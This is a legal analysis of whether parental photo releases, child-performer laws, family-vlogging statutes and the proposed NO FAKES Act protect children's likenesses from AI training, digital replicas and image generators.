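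The fourth step is the weakest. The legislature named the parent as the person whose signature counts, but did not specify how long the release lasts. Simons relied on the principle that minors are bound when a statute expressly permits them to make a type of agreement, but sections 50 and 51 do not expressly permit a release that lasts forever.

Simons also reasoned that the fashion and advertising business "necessarily uses minors for its work" and needs to know that the pictures it has paid for will stay usable. Shields had argued that the releases were void because no court had approved them, as New York law provided for child performers' contracts. Simons answered that this law covered actors, musicians, dancers and athletes, but not models. He added that a model might work for many photographers, one session at a time, and that a fee of $450 hardly justified "elaborate court proceedings".

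A hearing before every photo session would be absurd, but the fee is a poor guide to how much scrutiny a release needs. It shows only what the child earned, not how much the pictures might earn for others or harm her later. Judged by the fee, the $50 that Google's contractor TELUS offered parents for filming their children would justify even less scrutiny.

Simons added that a worried parent could write limits into the release, because a photographer's immunity is "no broader than the consent executed to him". This rule helps a parent who reads the form and has enough bargaining power to change it. It also gives a child an argument against uses the form does not cover, which matters for AI.

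### The dissent: stopping future uses only

Three dissenting judges would have let Shields cancel her mother's consent. Judge Jasen wrote for them that Shields wanted only to stop Gross from using the pictures again, not to undo anything he had already done with her mother's permission. Gross would have kept his past earnings, and nobody would have had to recall a book.

Jasen saw parental consent and the power to cancel as two protections for the same child. The parent guards the child's interests first, and if the parent fails, the child can correct the mistake. He wrote that the argument that the mother could have limited the release "avoids the issue", because the daughter had to live with her mother's failure to do so. Jasen also noted that the legislature had removed the power to cancel mostly from contracts that plainly benefit the minor, such as student loans, and nobody could assume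 that an unlimited release does.

The two sides also disagreed about why the legislature had left models out of its law on performers' contracts. Simons thought the legislature considered a parent's judgment enough, while Jasen thought it meant models to keep the ordinary power to cancel. After the ruling, a child model could not cancel a release that a parent had signed, even though no judge had approved it.

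Under Jasen's remedy, a publisher that had paid for the right to reprint a picture could lose that right at any time, so publishers would presumably pay less for pictures of children. Jasen accepted this because New York courts had long held that adults who make contracts with minors do so at their own risk.

American copyright law suggests that a market can survive such a rule. Authors can take back rights starting 35 years after transferring them, and Mundy-Jackson, in *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism* (2026), points out that the trade in copyrights still thrives. A photographer who sold the copyright in a child's portrait might recover it one day, while the person in the portrait has no equivalent right under New York's rule.

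### Whether the release covers training

A photographer holding such a release might license an archive of old pictures to a company that builds image generators. The company could argue that training is a use, that the mother allowed use "for any purpose whatsoever", and that she gave up any say over the eventual use. The New York courts had already found that the wording set no limit. Although nobody in 1975 foresaw image generators, people sign releases this broad to cover unforeseen uses.

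The family could answer that the rest of the sentence concerns the display of pictures, since it mentions publishing and republishing, reproductions in colour or black and white, and accompanying "printed matter". In that context, "any purpose" means any purpose for which someone might show the photograph, and a company that trains a model on the photograph doesn't show it to anyone.

A recent case about adults involved similar wording. Two voice actors sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr to the company Lovo, which allegedly used them to train its speech software and sold clones of their voices. Lovo relied on Fiverr's standard licence, which permitted use "for any purpose" except certain commercials. Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, did not decide whether that wording covers AI training. The actors had plausibly alleged that Lovo's messages promised narrower uses,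 such as academic research, and that those promises overrode the licence. Teri Shields's side had similarly argued that the releases covered only the book, but the trial judge found otherwise. A parent who wants to use this argument therefore has reason to keep the messages in which a photographer describes the job.

On the wording alone, the company probably has the better case on training. It may not need the release, because sections 50 and 51 cover the use of a recognisable picture for advertising or trade, and training alone hardly counts as that.

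### Whether it covers a replica

Sections 50 and 51 apply more easily to a replica. Oetken held that "voice" in the statute includes AI clones, since New York courts already treated a recognisable computer-generated image as a person's picture. Selling the clones under invented names did not exempt Lovo. Anyone selling a recognisable replica of Shields as a child would therefore need consent, and the question is whether the release her mother signed in 1975 provides it.

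The photographer could argue that the release covers a generated picture of the girl in a new pose, because it allowed portraits "distorted in character, or form" and even the use of an invented name. Oetken also applied a rule that general words in a statute cover later inventions, and the photographer could ask a court to read "any purpose whatsoever" the same way. But a release records what two people agreed to at the time and, unlike a statute, isn't written for an unknown future.

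The better reading for the family is that a photographer can distort only an existing picture. The release covered photographs of the girl and "reproductions thereof", made by the photographer. An AI replica can show her in places she never went, doing things she never did on camera.

An older New York trial court ruling, *Russell v. Marboro Books* (1959), supports them. A model had posed for a bookseller's advertisement and signed a release. According to her complaint, the bookseller sold the film for $200 to a bedsheet maker, which altered the picture to put her beside an elderly man with a vulgar book. Under the court's general rule, advance consent is "strictly confined" to acts substantially like those the person agreed to. A replica departs further from the original photograph than that retouching did.

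The family should therefore have the stronger case on replicas, though no New York court appears to have decided the point for a parent's release. That case would be stronger still if the child was not a professional. In *Bateman v. Sport Photo and EMS, Inc.* (1983), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York considered a photo release that an amateur runner had signed to enter a race. The judge refused to read it as broadly as the releases that models sign to advance their careers. A parent who signs a form so that a child can join a swimming club is in much the same position as the runner.

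A release also protects only the people it covers. *Carmen Electra's Crusade Against Strip Clubs Continues*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, reports a case about clubs that had used models' photographs without a licence. The court held that the clubs could not rely on releases the models had signed for other advertisers. By the same logic, a company that scraped a child model's pictures from a website could not rely on the mother's release, but a company with a licence from the photographer could try to.

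### What a ban on future uses would stop

Jasen's remedy was simple to apply to photographs because anyone can tell an old printing from a new one. It would work almost as well for a replica, since each new picture or clip is a new use. Oetken reasoned similarly about the one-year limit for claims under section 51, which normally runs from first publication, even if the person did not know of it. Because Lovo's software kept producing new speech in the actors' voices, he accepted that each new batch might restart the one-year period.

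Jasen's rule applies less clearly to a general image model that a company trained before the child cancelled. The company would compare it to a book already sold. The former child model could reply that the company profits from her picture again whenever it sells access to the image model. The company's comparison seems a better fit, because nobody can trace a particular sale to her photograph. Jasen's rule would keep her pictures out of the next training run and stop the sale of replicas, but it would probably leave the existing image model alone.

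### New York law since 1983

The ruling still stands. *Mother Knows Best* (Jefferson, 1984) soon proposed legislation to protect minors in Shields's position, but a parent can still give the written consent that the statute requires. The law has also covered voices since 1995 (*New York*, in the online guide Right of Publicity Roadmap).

New York has since restricted what a release can do about replicas. The New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) gives the text of a law that applies to agreements for personal or professional services. It voids a replica clause that meets three conditions:

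- The clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated clear, separately signed terms nor a union agreement that deals with replicas.

The phrase "any purpose whatsoever" would fail the specificity test, but a vague clause remains enforceable for uses that fit the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original photography. The first condition, that the replica replaces work the person would otherwise have done, fits childhood pictures poorly. A woman of 30 cannot pose as a ten-year-old, so a company could argue that a replica of her as a child replaces no such work. The law also does not mention training. Under the enacting bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general obligations law* (2023), it applies only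 to contracts made or modified from 1 January 2025, so it does not cover releases from 1975 or 2015 unless the parties change them.

A second law, the Fashion Workers Act, took effect in June 2025. It requires modelling agencies and their clients to get separate, specific written consent before they create or use a model's digital replica, according to Wigdor LLP's *New York State Fashion Workers Act Becomes Law*. Photographers count as clients, according to the law firm Hinshaw's *How Does New York State's Fashion Workers Act Impact Modeling Businesses* (2025), so they could no longer rely on one general form for both the pictures and a replica. For a ten-year-old, a parent would presumably sign the second form too, and neither law lets the child cancel that consent later.

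### Refusing to enforce old licences for AI

Mundy-Jackson wants courts to go further and refuse to enforce broad or perpetual likeness licences for AI-generated performances, including licences signed before the technology existed. Many signers, such as college athletes and television contestants, had little bargaining power. Mundy-Jackson finds it especially troubling that parents have signed away their children's rights and that courts seem unwilling to limit this.

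The argument draws on a rule of contract law: if a singer breaks a promise to perform, a court may award damages but will not force the singer on stage. A company with a replica can produce the performance without the singer's cooperation, and the audience may not notice the difference. Licences can also pass to another company, so someone who trusted the first company may end up with their replica performing for a different one.

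A child whose parent signed away such rights made no choice and may have received none of the money. So the objection that adults may want to sell these rights, as a retired actor might for the income, has little force in the child's case.

Mundy-Jackson also urges judges to be cautious and leave new property rights to legislatures. But Carro and Simons deferred to the legislature as well, and Shields lost. Deference protects the person pictured only if courts refuse to enforce the release until the legislature acts. This seems the fairer default for replicas, because a company can ask for specific permission later, but a person cannot replace their face. A New York court could do this without overruling *Shields v. Gross*, by holding that a parent who signed a release for photographs never agreed to a replica.

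## Child-performer law and its extension to family video channels

New York's system of court approval for child performers did not cover Brooke Shields because she was a model. California and several other states have similar laws, and since 2023 some legislatures have adapted them for children whose parents film them for money.

### Jackie Coogan's earnings

Jackie Coogan, whom Charlie Chaplin discovered in 1919, became famous as a boy for his part in *The Kid*. As a young adult, Coogan learned that his late father had spent most of his childhood earnings. The father had broken no law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1247 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a recent bill. California still entitles parents to a child's earnings unless an exception applies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1247 (Padilla)* (2026).

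California created such an exception in the late 1930s. Under the Coogan law, 15% of a child's earnings from entertainment work must go into a blocked trust account. The employer must deposit the money within 15 business days, and neither the child nor the family can withdraw it before the child turns 18 unless a court allows it (Nixon Peabody's *How Coogan's Law and the Child Content Creator Rights Act affect young creators* (2024)). A child who earns $100,000 is therefore sure of only $15,000. New York and some other states require these accounts. The Assembly committee lists Shirley Temple, Macaulay Culkin and Gary Coleman among the later child actors whose parents left them a fraction of what they had earned.

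Child-labour rules limit the work itself, for example by capping a young performer's hours or requiring an employer to obtain a certificate before hiring a child. Once the child has worked the permitted hours and the employer has paid 15% of the child's earnings into trust, these rules give the child no say over what a studio does with the recording, whether it repeats the film on television or trains a model on it.

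### What a judge's approval does

A studio needs to know that a child performer will not cancel the contract halfway through filming. Under the California Family Code, any party to the contract, including the studio, can ask a court to approve it. The other parties must receive notice and a chance to be heard. If the judge approves the contract, the child can never cancel it on grounds of age. The approval covers every term, including options to extend the contract (FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*).

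New York's law has the same effect, according to Timmins-Reed's law review article *Crayons, Contests, & Copyright*. In the 1940s case *Warner Bros. v. Brodel*, the California Supreme Court reasoned that performers often start young, so children benefit if employers can rely on contracts with them. A judge can consider whether the terms are reasonable given the child's finances and schooling at the time, and whether they help the child's talent and career.

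Suppose a child performer's contract lets the studio train AI on the child's voice. The child can cancel the contract until shortly after turning 18 unless a judge approves it. Approval makes the AI clause as binding as the salary terms, so the child's protection depends largely on whether the judge notices the clause and asks what it means. A parent with custody normally serves as the child's guardian ad litem, who represents the child in the proceedings, unless the court decides that the child needs someone else. The judge may therefore hear only from the studio and the parent who negotiated the deal.

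Court approval still has an advantage over a parent's signature, because a judge with no stake in the deal reads the contract before it binds the child. New York's law also sets the three-year limit that came up in Shields's case.

These laws cover performances but not what children write or draw. Google's annual "Doodle for Google" contest invites schoolchildren to redraw its logo. The entry form, which a parent must also sign, grants Google a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use the drawing "for any purpose". Timmins-Reed wants states to extend court approval to licences like this, so that a judge would check the terms and the law would protect any money the child made. In return, the child would lose the power to cancel the licence. That might be fair when the licence is valuable, but courts could not review every entry in a national drawing contest.

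### Children filmed by their parents

Family vloggers post videos of their daily lives and earn money from advertising and sponsors. Ryan Kaji, an 11-year-old, earned $27 million in 2021, according to Route Fifty's *New 'kidfluencer' law allows child social media stars to sue parents* (2023). California's Coogan law originally did little for such children because it applied to employment, and a parent who films a child at home signs no contract. In 2024, the state extended the law to children who contract to work as content creators and covered parents' own channels in a separate act.

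Illinois acted first, in 2023. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0556* applies to children under 16 who appear or are discussed in at least 30% of a vlogger's paid video over a 30-day period. The vlogger must keep records and put part of the earnings in a trust until the child turns 18. But the act also exempted vlogging from the rest of the state's child labour law, so children filmed at home did not need the certificate required of other working children. The original bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1782* (2023), would have let people request permanent deletion of the videos at 18. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill.

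California's 2024 act covers children under 18 if their family earns at least $1,250 from its videos in a month and other conditions are met (LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 764* (2024)). Parents can replace the act's terms with their own contract only if a court approves it after considering whether it benefits the child at least as much. A second California act, signed on 30 September 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, adds a right to deletion at 18 (GovBuddy's *SB 1247* (2026)).

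Minnesota went further by barring children under 14 from the "work of content creation", which starts when a child appears in 30% of a creator's paid video. The ban, in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Compensation for Internet Content Creation*, took effect in July 2025. If a creator features a child under 14 anyway, the child is owed everything the creator earned from those appearances, minus any amount due to another child.

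The Utah Legislature passed *Child Actor Regulations* (2025) after Shari Franke testified that parents "bribe and shame" children into sharing their most vulnerable moments. Her mother, Ruby Franke, had run a YouTube channel about the family's six children and pleaded guilty in 2023 to aggravated child abuse. The law covers only channels that earn at least $150,000 a year, so it leaves out most families who make some money from their videos.

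A French law of October 2020 extended the country's rules for child performers and models to online videos, according to Studer (2020), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*. If a child under 16 is the main subject of videos that make money, the parents must get official approval first. They submit a description of the filming conditions and a medical certificate, according to OPEN's guide for French parents, *Enfants influenceurs* (2025). Part of the income goes to the Caisse des Dépôts, a state-owned financial institution. Under the text that the Assemblée nationale adopted, the authorities can go to court over videos posted without approval. France has since extended the rules from video platforms to social networks such as Instagram.

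| Law | Earnings set aside for the child | Minimum age | Right to have videos deleted | Age at which the child can use it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | At least half the child's share of screen time, applied to gross earnings | None | None | – | – |
| California | The child's share of screen time, multiplied by 0.65 | None | Yes, for paid content (from 2027) | 18 | The parent, guardian or relative who posted it |
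| Minnesota | Under 14: everything earned from the child's appearances. From 14: as in Illinois | 14 | Yes | 13 | Whoever posted the video or controls the account |
| Utah | Half the child's share of screen time, applied to income after costs | None | Yes, but the creator can refuse and a court then decides | 18 | The content creator |
| France | A part, held by the Caisse des Dépôts | None, but under-16s need official approval | Yes | Any age under 18, without a parent's consent | The platform |

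Other states are following. The Montana Legislature's *Child Digital Protection Act* (2025) combines trust payments with a right to request removal. According to the legal site Divorce.law, Tennessee's legislature voted in April 2026 to ban monetised content that relies heavily on children under 14 and to give older teenagers a right to deletion.

### A girl filmed from age 4 to 12

Suppose a mother films her only child from age 4 to 12. The girl is on screen for 60% of every video, and the channel earns $200,000 a year. For simplicity, suppose also that the mother has no costs and that today's laws applied throughout.

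In Illinois the mother would have to save at least $60,000 a year for her daughter, and Utah's formula gives the same amount. In California she would have to save $78,000, which is 60% of the earnings ($120,000) multiplied by 0.65. The multiplier appears only in the section on record-keeping, and the section on payment provides for a share in proportion to the child's appearances, so the daughter could argue for the full $120,000. In Minnesota the daughter would be owed all $200,000, and her mother would have broken the state's ban every year.

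State laws differ on whether people who appeared in a parent's videos as children can have them removed once they turn 18. Illinois gives them no such right. Minnesota requires the parent to delete the videos on request but sets no deadline. In California, the parent has ten business days to delete the videos or edit the person out. The platform must provide a clear way to make the request and, if the request doesn't reach the parent directly, pass it on within three business days, but it does not have to delete anything itself.

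In Utah the platform also passes on the request, and the mother has ten business days to comply or explain her refusal. If she refuses, the daughter can sue. The judge must weigh the distress or embarrassment the videos cause against the mother's interest in them and any public interest. California judges also consider several factors before ordering a deletion, but every factor concerns harm to the person filmed.

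Someone who turns 18 now and was last filmed at 12 appeared in videos made in about 2020 or earlier, before any of these American laws existed. The California and Minnesota deletion rights have no cut-off date for older videos. Utah's right is less certain to cover them because it belongs to a "qualifying minor", a status that creators have had to assess each January only since the act took effect.

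The daughter may face another difficulty in California. The act applies if she featured in at least 30% of what her mother shared on social media, but it does not specify a period. If the mother spent the next six years posting baking videos, she could argue that her daughter now featured in less than 30% of the whole account. A court might reject that argument, since it would let parents escape the law by continuing to post.

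In France, the daughter could have asked the platform to remove the videos when she was ten, without her parents' consent, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explains. At 18 she would rely on the GDPR's right to erasure. Another French law, *Loi no 2024-120 du 19 février 2024* (Journal officiel, 2024), lets the data protection regulator go to court if an erasure request gets no response.

If an AI company copied the videos when the daughter was seven and used them to train a video generator, none of the four American laws requires the company to do anything. The Illinois and Minnesota acts state that they affect no one other than the creator and the child. In California and Utah, the daughter can sue only the person who made the videos. If her mother deletes them, that prevents only later copying, and by then the earliest videos have been online for 14 years. In Minnesota, the daughter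 could have asked for deletion at 13.

The company might instead have paid the mother for a licence to the channel's archive. It is unclear whether the daughter would receive a share of that fee. Miller (2025) objects in *The Dark Reality of Family Vlogging* that Minnesota never defined gross income for content creators, so a reluctant parent could set aside money from only some sources. Miller suggests a definition that explicitly includes licensing. Even if she received a share, the daughter could not end the licence through a deletion request, because such a request covers only posts on a platform.

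In France she could ask the AI company to erase its copies of the videos under the GDPR. Any demand about the model itself would depend, as with Meta, on whether it contains her personal data. If someone sold a recognisable replica of her, an American court would apply the right of publicity. It might also apply the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would limit licences for children's replicas, if that becomes law.

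### Suing one's own parent

No reported judgment appears to involve a child suing a parent under one of the American laws. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in April 2026 that nobody seemed to have challenged the Minnesota or Utah law in court. It is still early, because the trusts pay out at 18 and the oldest children covered by the Illinois act, who were 15 when it took effect in July 2024, began to reach that age only in mid-2026.

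But the laws may see little use even later, because the person who must pay or delete is usually the child's own parent. Miller doubts that a minor would know enough to sue, or be willing to. The parent who kept the money is also the obvious guardian to run the minor's lawsuit. Utah addresses part of this problem by letting people sue over missing payments until five years after they turn 18. It also overrides arbitration clauses in later contracts between the child and the creator, so a parent cannot use one to keep the dispute out of court.

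In Minnesota the state attorney general can enforce the ban on featuring younger children, but Miller questions whether the office will do so in less publicised cases unless the child acts first. The attorney general cannot enforce the section on deletion. The right to sue over deletion belongs to "the minor", so a 19-year-old whose mother ignores a deletion request would have to persuade a court that the term includes adults who were filmed as children.

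California instead relies on a financial penalty. A relative who ignores a valid request owes $3,000 for each day of delay, or more than $1 million over a year. The Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed the bill, argued that fixed penalties this large would invite abusive lawsuits. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy replied that most parents would take the videos down if asked, and that the law was for parents whom money had made unwilling. That seems right, and for those parents the threat may be enough. It is less effective against a parent who has already spent the earnings, and a daughter may hesitate to bankrupt the household where her younger brothers live.

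The French approach avoids much of this conflict because a child can go to the platform and the authorities can check the filming before it starts. California's legislators did not make platforms liable. If they had required platforms to remove the videos, the child would not have to sue a parent, but platforms might have deleted too much, including videos of siblings who were happy to leave them online.

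American courts may also have to decide whether a state can force parents to delete their own videos at all, and the question could arise the first time a parent refuses a request and fights it in court. The Senate committee warned that the California bill touched on creative expression, minors' privacy and parents' rights, and it found no case law on how these fit together. A trust account requirement is less open to such a challenge, because parents can comply without taking down any videos.

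## The NO FAKES Act's limits on licensing a child's digital replica

Under the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill numbered S. 4591, a company's permission to use a child's AI replica would end when the child turns 18, whether or not anyone asked. None of the laws or rulings discussed so far does this. Some state laws on family video channels let people have old videos taken down at 18, but they have to ask. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the bill in May 2026, and the Judiciary Committee reported an amended version on 24 June.

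### A federal right over one's own replica

The bill would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their own voice or appearance. A replica must be highly realistic, be readily identifiable as that person, and either show something the person never did or materially alter the "fundamental character" of something they did. Reprinting a real photograph doesn't count, so the bill would not have helped Brooke Shields against her photographer.

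People could license this right but not sell it outright during their lifetime, and the committee's version also stops creditors from taking it. An adult's licence could last no more than ten years. It would have to be in writing, carry the adult's own signature, and include "a reasonably specific description of the intended uses". For anyone under 18, the conditions are stricter:

- The licence can last at most five years, and it ends when the child turns 18 even if the five years are not up.
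- It must be in writing, with the signature of the child or an "authorized representative".
- It must describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity.
- A court must approve it under state law.

The original bill let a representative sign a license for an adult or a minor. The committee removed that option for living adults but kept it for minors, since someone usually has to sign for a young child. The bill doesn't define the representative, who could be a parent or perhaps a manager. It also doesn't require the child to agree, even at 16.

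### Signed at 12, signed at 15

Suppose a toy company wants a girl's voice for a talking doll. On her 12th birthday her father signs a ten-year licence, and a judge approves it. The bill makes a minor's licence valid "only to the extent" that it lasts no more than five years, so this one would still be valid but would end when she turned 17. To use her voice until she turned 18, the company would need a new licence and a second court approval. From 18, she would have to sign any new licence herself, and it could last until she was 28.

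If a boy signs the same contract on his 15th birthday, the licence ends after three years instead of five, because he turns 18.

The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. A company could use a child's face throughout childhood by licensing it at ages 1, 6, 11 and 16, but it would have to go before a judge each time. That is an improvement on New York's rule for photo releases, under which a release signed once by a parent can last forever.

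How much court approval protects a child depends on state law, because the bill leaves the approval procedure to the states. It does not create a procedure for states without hearings like those California and New York hold for child performers, or for children who are not performers. In those cases, a company might find no court able to approve its licence, which would amount to a ban on licensing the child's replica.

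A California court's approval normally prevents a minor from cancelling a contract. Under the bill, that approval would bind the girl with the talking doll to the replica permission only until she was 17. The rest of her contract, such as an option for another season of a television series, would continue.

### Replicas that outlast the licence

A separate clause weakens the rule that a child's licence ends at 18. If a recording, image or film already contains a replica that the licence authorised, the company may keep using it "in a manner consistent with the terms of that license" after the licence ends. An advertisement made with a girl's cloned voice when she was 14 could run when she was 30 if the licence allowed it.

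Without the clause, a studio that used a child actor's replica in one scene might have to withdraw the film on the actor's 18th birthday, and few studios would take that risk. But the clause also covers unreleased works. A company could generate several thousand clips in the last week of the licence, store them, and release them over the following decades. Congress could close this gap by protecting only works released before the licence ended. Until it did, the judge who approved the licence would have to notice the problem and insist on an end date for every use.

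The dissenting judges in Shields's case wanted the reverse, an end to future uses even of existing pictures.

If a doll that speaks in a child's licensed voice plays only a fixed set of recorded phrases, the company could probably keep selling it after the licence ended, provided the licence allowed such sales. If the doll generates new sentences with voice software, each one is probably a new replica, which the ended licence no longer covers. The company might argue that the software itself is the replica and that it may keep using it. The bill's definition of a replica makes this argument difficult, because it requires a recording, an image, an audiovisual work or a transmission, and a trained voice model is none of these.

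However, the company could keep the voice model indefinitely as long as it released nothing new from it, and the girl would have no way to check.

### The exemption for union agreements

If a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas governs the licence, none of the limits apply: not the five-year maximum, the expiry when the child turns 18 or the need for court approval.

It would cover many of the best-known child actors. The main American film and television agreements are between the studios and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and include rules on replicas, which SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) explains to members. Union members approved the current agreement on 4 June, as Wiggin's *AI and the Creative Industries* notes, and it runs from July 2026 to June 2030. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative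 Agreement* (2026), it forbids producers to use a minor's replica to show the minor nude or in simulated sexual activity, "including by ageing up or de-aging the minor".

Children also benefit from the agreement's rules for all performers:

- Producers need a business reason that they can state before asking to scan someone.
- They must limit access to replicas and protect them from copying.
- If they transfer a replica to another company, they normally remain responsible for how it is used.
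- For films that start shooting from July 2027, they need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.

The talent agents' summary of these protections does not include a rule that the license expires when the child turns 18. Performers may also have limited freedom to withhold consent. Under the previous agreement, a producer could refuse to hire someone who would not agree to a replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024). When the performer is a child, the decision falls to a parent, who may badly want the child to get the part.

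A union negotiates for thousands of performers, has lawyers, can take disputes to arbitration, and can revise its terms every few years, whereas Congress may not return to a statute for decades. These are good reasons to defer to a union by not requiring a court hearing for every job, but they don't explain why a child on a union film set should lose the right to decide again at 18. If a court approved the contract under California law, that child might be unable to cancel a replica clause as an adult, while the girl with the talking doll would be free of hers.

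### Tools and training

The bill would prohibit making an unauthorised replica available to the public. It would also prohibit offering a product that is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual", has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose.

An app sold to generate one child star's voice would fall into the second category. A general image generator would not, even if the developer had trained it on thousands of that child's photographs and it produced her face whenever someone typed her name. The bill shields makers of general tools from liability for replicas that users publish with them. It does not list training as unlawful conduct, so families whose photographs were in LAION-5B would have no claim under it for the training.

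A child in that dataset might have a claim if a generated picture looked like her. But the committee added a defence for "purely coincidental" resemblance to anyone who is not publicly known or whose likeness has no commercial value, which describes nearly every child. That is fair to someone who generates an imaginary face that happens to match a real one. The defence should fail if the model reproduced a training photograph, because the resemblance would not be coincidental, but the family would have trouble proving that the model had done so.

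Under the bill, a person who publishes a replica would be liable only if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that nobody authorised it. Damages would then be at least $5,000 per work for an individual and $25,000 for most companies. A website that hosts users' uploads would have to take a replica down after receiving a proper notice and block later uploads of the same file. If someone generates a slightly different picture of the same child, the family would have to send another notice.

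Parents and guardians can send these notices and sue on a minor's behalf. Whoever sues must do so within three years of when they discovered the replica or should have discovered it, and the bill doesn't pause that limit during childhood. A girl who finds a replica at 13, and whose parents don't sue, could lose the right to sue at 16 unless a court made an allowance for her age. Utah's law on family channels, by contrast, lets people sue over missing payments until they are 23.

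The union agreement covers AI training but requires little of studios. A studio paid to let an unaffiliated company train a commercially available AI system on its films must notify the union and, on request, discuss the deal, including any payment to performers, but neither the child nor the parent can refuse the use of the films for training.

### California's contract law

California's Assembly Bill 2602, passed in 2024, closely resembles New York's law on digital replica clauses. Both void a clause on the same three conditions, which concern lost in-person work, vague wording and the lack of a lawyer or union agreement. Unlike New York's law, California's applies to new replica performances made from January 2025, whatever the date of the contract.

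| | Longest term | Ends at 18 | Who must sign | Court approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult's licence under the bill | 10 years | – | The adult | No |
| Minor's licence under the bill | 5 years | Yes | The minor or a representative | Yes |
| Minor's licence under a union agreement on replicas | No limit in the bill | No | No rule in the bill | Not under the bill |
| California's 2024 law, any age | None | No | No rule | No |

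California's law makes no special provision for children. If a lawyer negotiates a clear clause for a ten-year-old, it can be enforced for as long as the contract lasts, although the child may be able to cancel the contract if no court has approved it. The NO FAKES Act would limit how long a license can last even when a lawyer negotiated it. This suits children better, because a lawyer cannot know what a ten-year-old will want at 25.

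The bill would leave California's and New York's laws in force. It would override state claims over replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, but not claims that existed on 2 January 2025. If a state later gave child actors a stronger claim over replicas in films, federal law could override that claim.

### Letting someone else hold the licence

Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the bill's whole approach to licensing is a mistake. Her *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate* (2024) analysed an earlier version with the same limits for minors. She called those limits somewhat better than the rules for adults, but objected that a "reasonably specific" description may still be very broad. A licence for a series of short films by one company might satisfy it, and the company could then make the replica say and do things the person never saw or approved.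 She also criticised the union exemption and the continued use of old replicas.

She thinks children who are old enough should have to agree to each specific use of their replica, in addition to a parent's or manager's approval. This would fill a gap in the bill. A 15-year-old can have a view on whether her replica should advertise sweets or appear in a horror film, and a judge could easily ask her.

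Rothman later broadened this objection in an interview with Popp in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, arguing that nobody should be able to own a living person's likeness or voice, even if that person is willing to sell. She pointed out that the law already forbids people to sell their votes or to sell themselves into slavery. She worries that a federal licensing system would create a large market in replicas, many of them showing performances that the person never specifically approved. She thinks Congress should not pass a law that would make matters worse.

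The interview gives the example of young athletes, whom recruiters now approach as early as middle school. Parents might sign away a child's name, voice and likeness to an agent for what looks like a lot of money. The bill would help that child by limiting the replica licence. Unless a union agreement applied, a perpetual licence would need a judge's approval and would end within five years or when the child turned 18, whichever came first. The bill would not affect the rest of the deal, such as the use of the child's name or real photographs. Her criticism therefore applies most strongly to the ten-year licences for adults and the union exemption. For children not covered by a union agreement, the bill would give others less control over their replicas than state law does now, though still more than she would allow.

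### Supporters, free speech and the Senate floor

Coons argues that all Americans should be able to decide how others use their voice and likeness, now that AI can show them saying things they never said. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who leads the bill with him, says it would protect musicians and other creators and help fight scams. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA collected more than 16,000 signatures in support, and that YouTube and TikTok also back the bill.

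The main objection concerns free speech. The trade group NetChoice told Roll Call that the bill would push platforms to remove lawful material, because a platform that hesitates risks heavy damages. Damages can reach $750,000 per work for a platform that has made no good-faith effort to comply. The bill exempts news, documentaries, satire and parody, but a platform has to judge quickly whether a clip qualifies, and deleting it is safer. To get a clip back, its maker must sign a statement before a notary, then wait at least 14 days for the platform to restore it. A student who posts a parody of a politician is unlikely to go to that trouble. The bill does discourage false complaints with a penalty of at least $25,000 for each knowing misrepresentation.

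These problems are serious but concern takedowns and damages. The limits on children's licences restrict what a company can obtain by contract, and Congress could pass them without the takedown system.

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although four senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech. On 30 September Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had voted for the bill in committee, objected. He questioned whether it might cover the AI-generated images that President Trump shares or satire from sites like The Onion, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn had also tried to combine the bill with children's online safety rules and limits on state AI laws, but Cruz told Trump that such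 a package could not pass the Senate.

By early December 2026 the Senate had not passed the bill. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to introduce it again. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* counts the 2026 bill as the proposal's fourth appearance, after a draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025.

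The delay matters for children whose parents are signing contracts now, because the bill would impose no liability for conduct covered by a licence signed before it became law. A perpetual replica licence that a parent signs for a six-year-old in 2026 would stay outside the federal limits even if Congress passed the same text in 2027.

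## Real children's faces in image generators: parents' uploads and the Grok lawsuits

The NO FAKES Act would limit what companies can license, but many AI pictures of real children involve no licence. Someone uploads a photograph, types a request and gets a new picture within seconds.

### School portraits from a chatbot

In autumn 2026 Carlie Bond photographed her three children against a plain background and asked ChatGPT to make the photos look like school pictures while keeping the children "exactly the same". Her TikTok post drew wide attention, according to The American Bazaar's *Parents turn to ChatGPT for cheaper school portraits* (2026). A mother of four replied that digital files of the official portraits would cost her just under $170. Others complained that ChatGPT changes people's faces even when told not to.

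Some parents use AI to remove the watermark from a school photographer's preview and print the photo without paying. *Say cheap* (Evans, 2026) cites an Association of Photographers finding that nearly 60% of school photographers say they have lost commissioned work to AI. A parent can decide for the child here, but not for the photographer, who normally owns the copyright.

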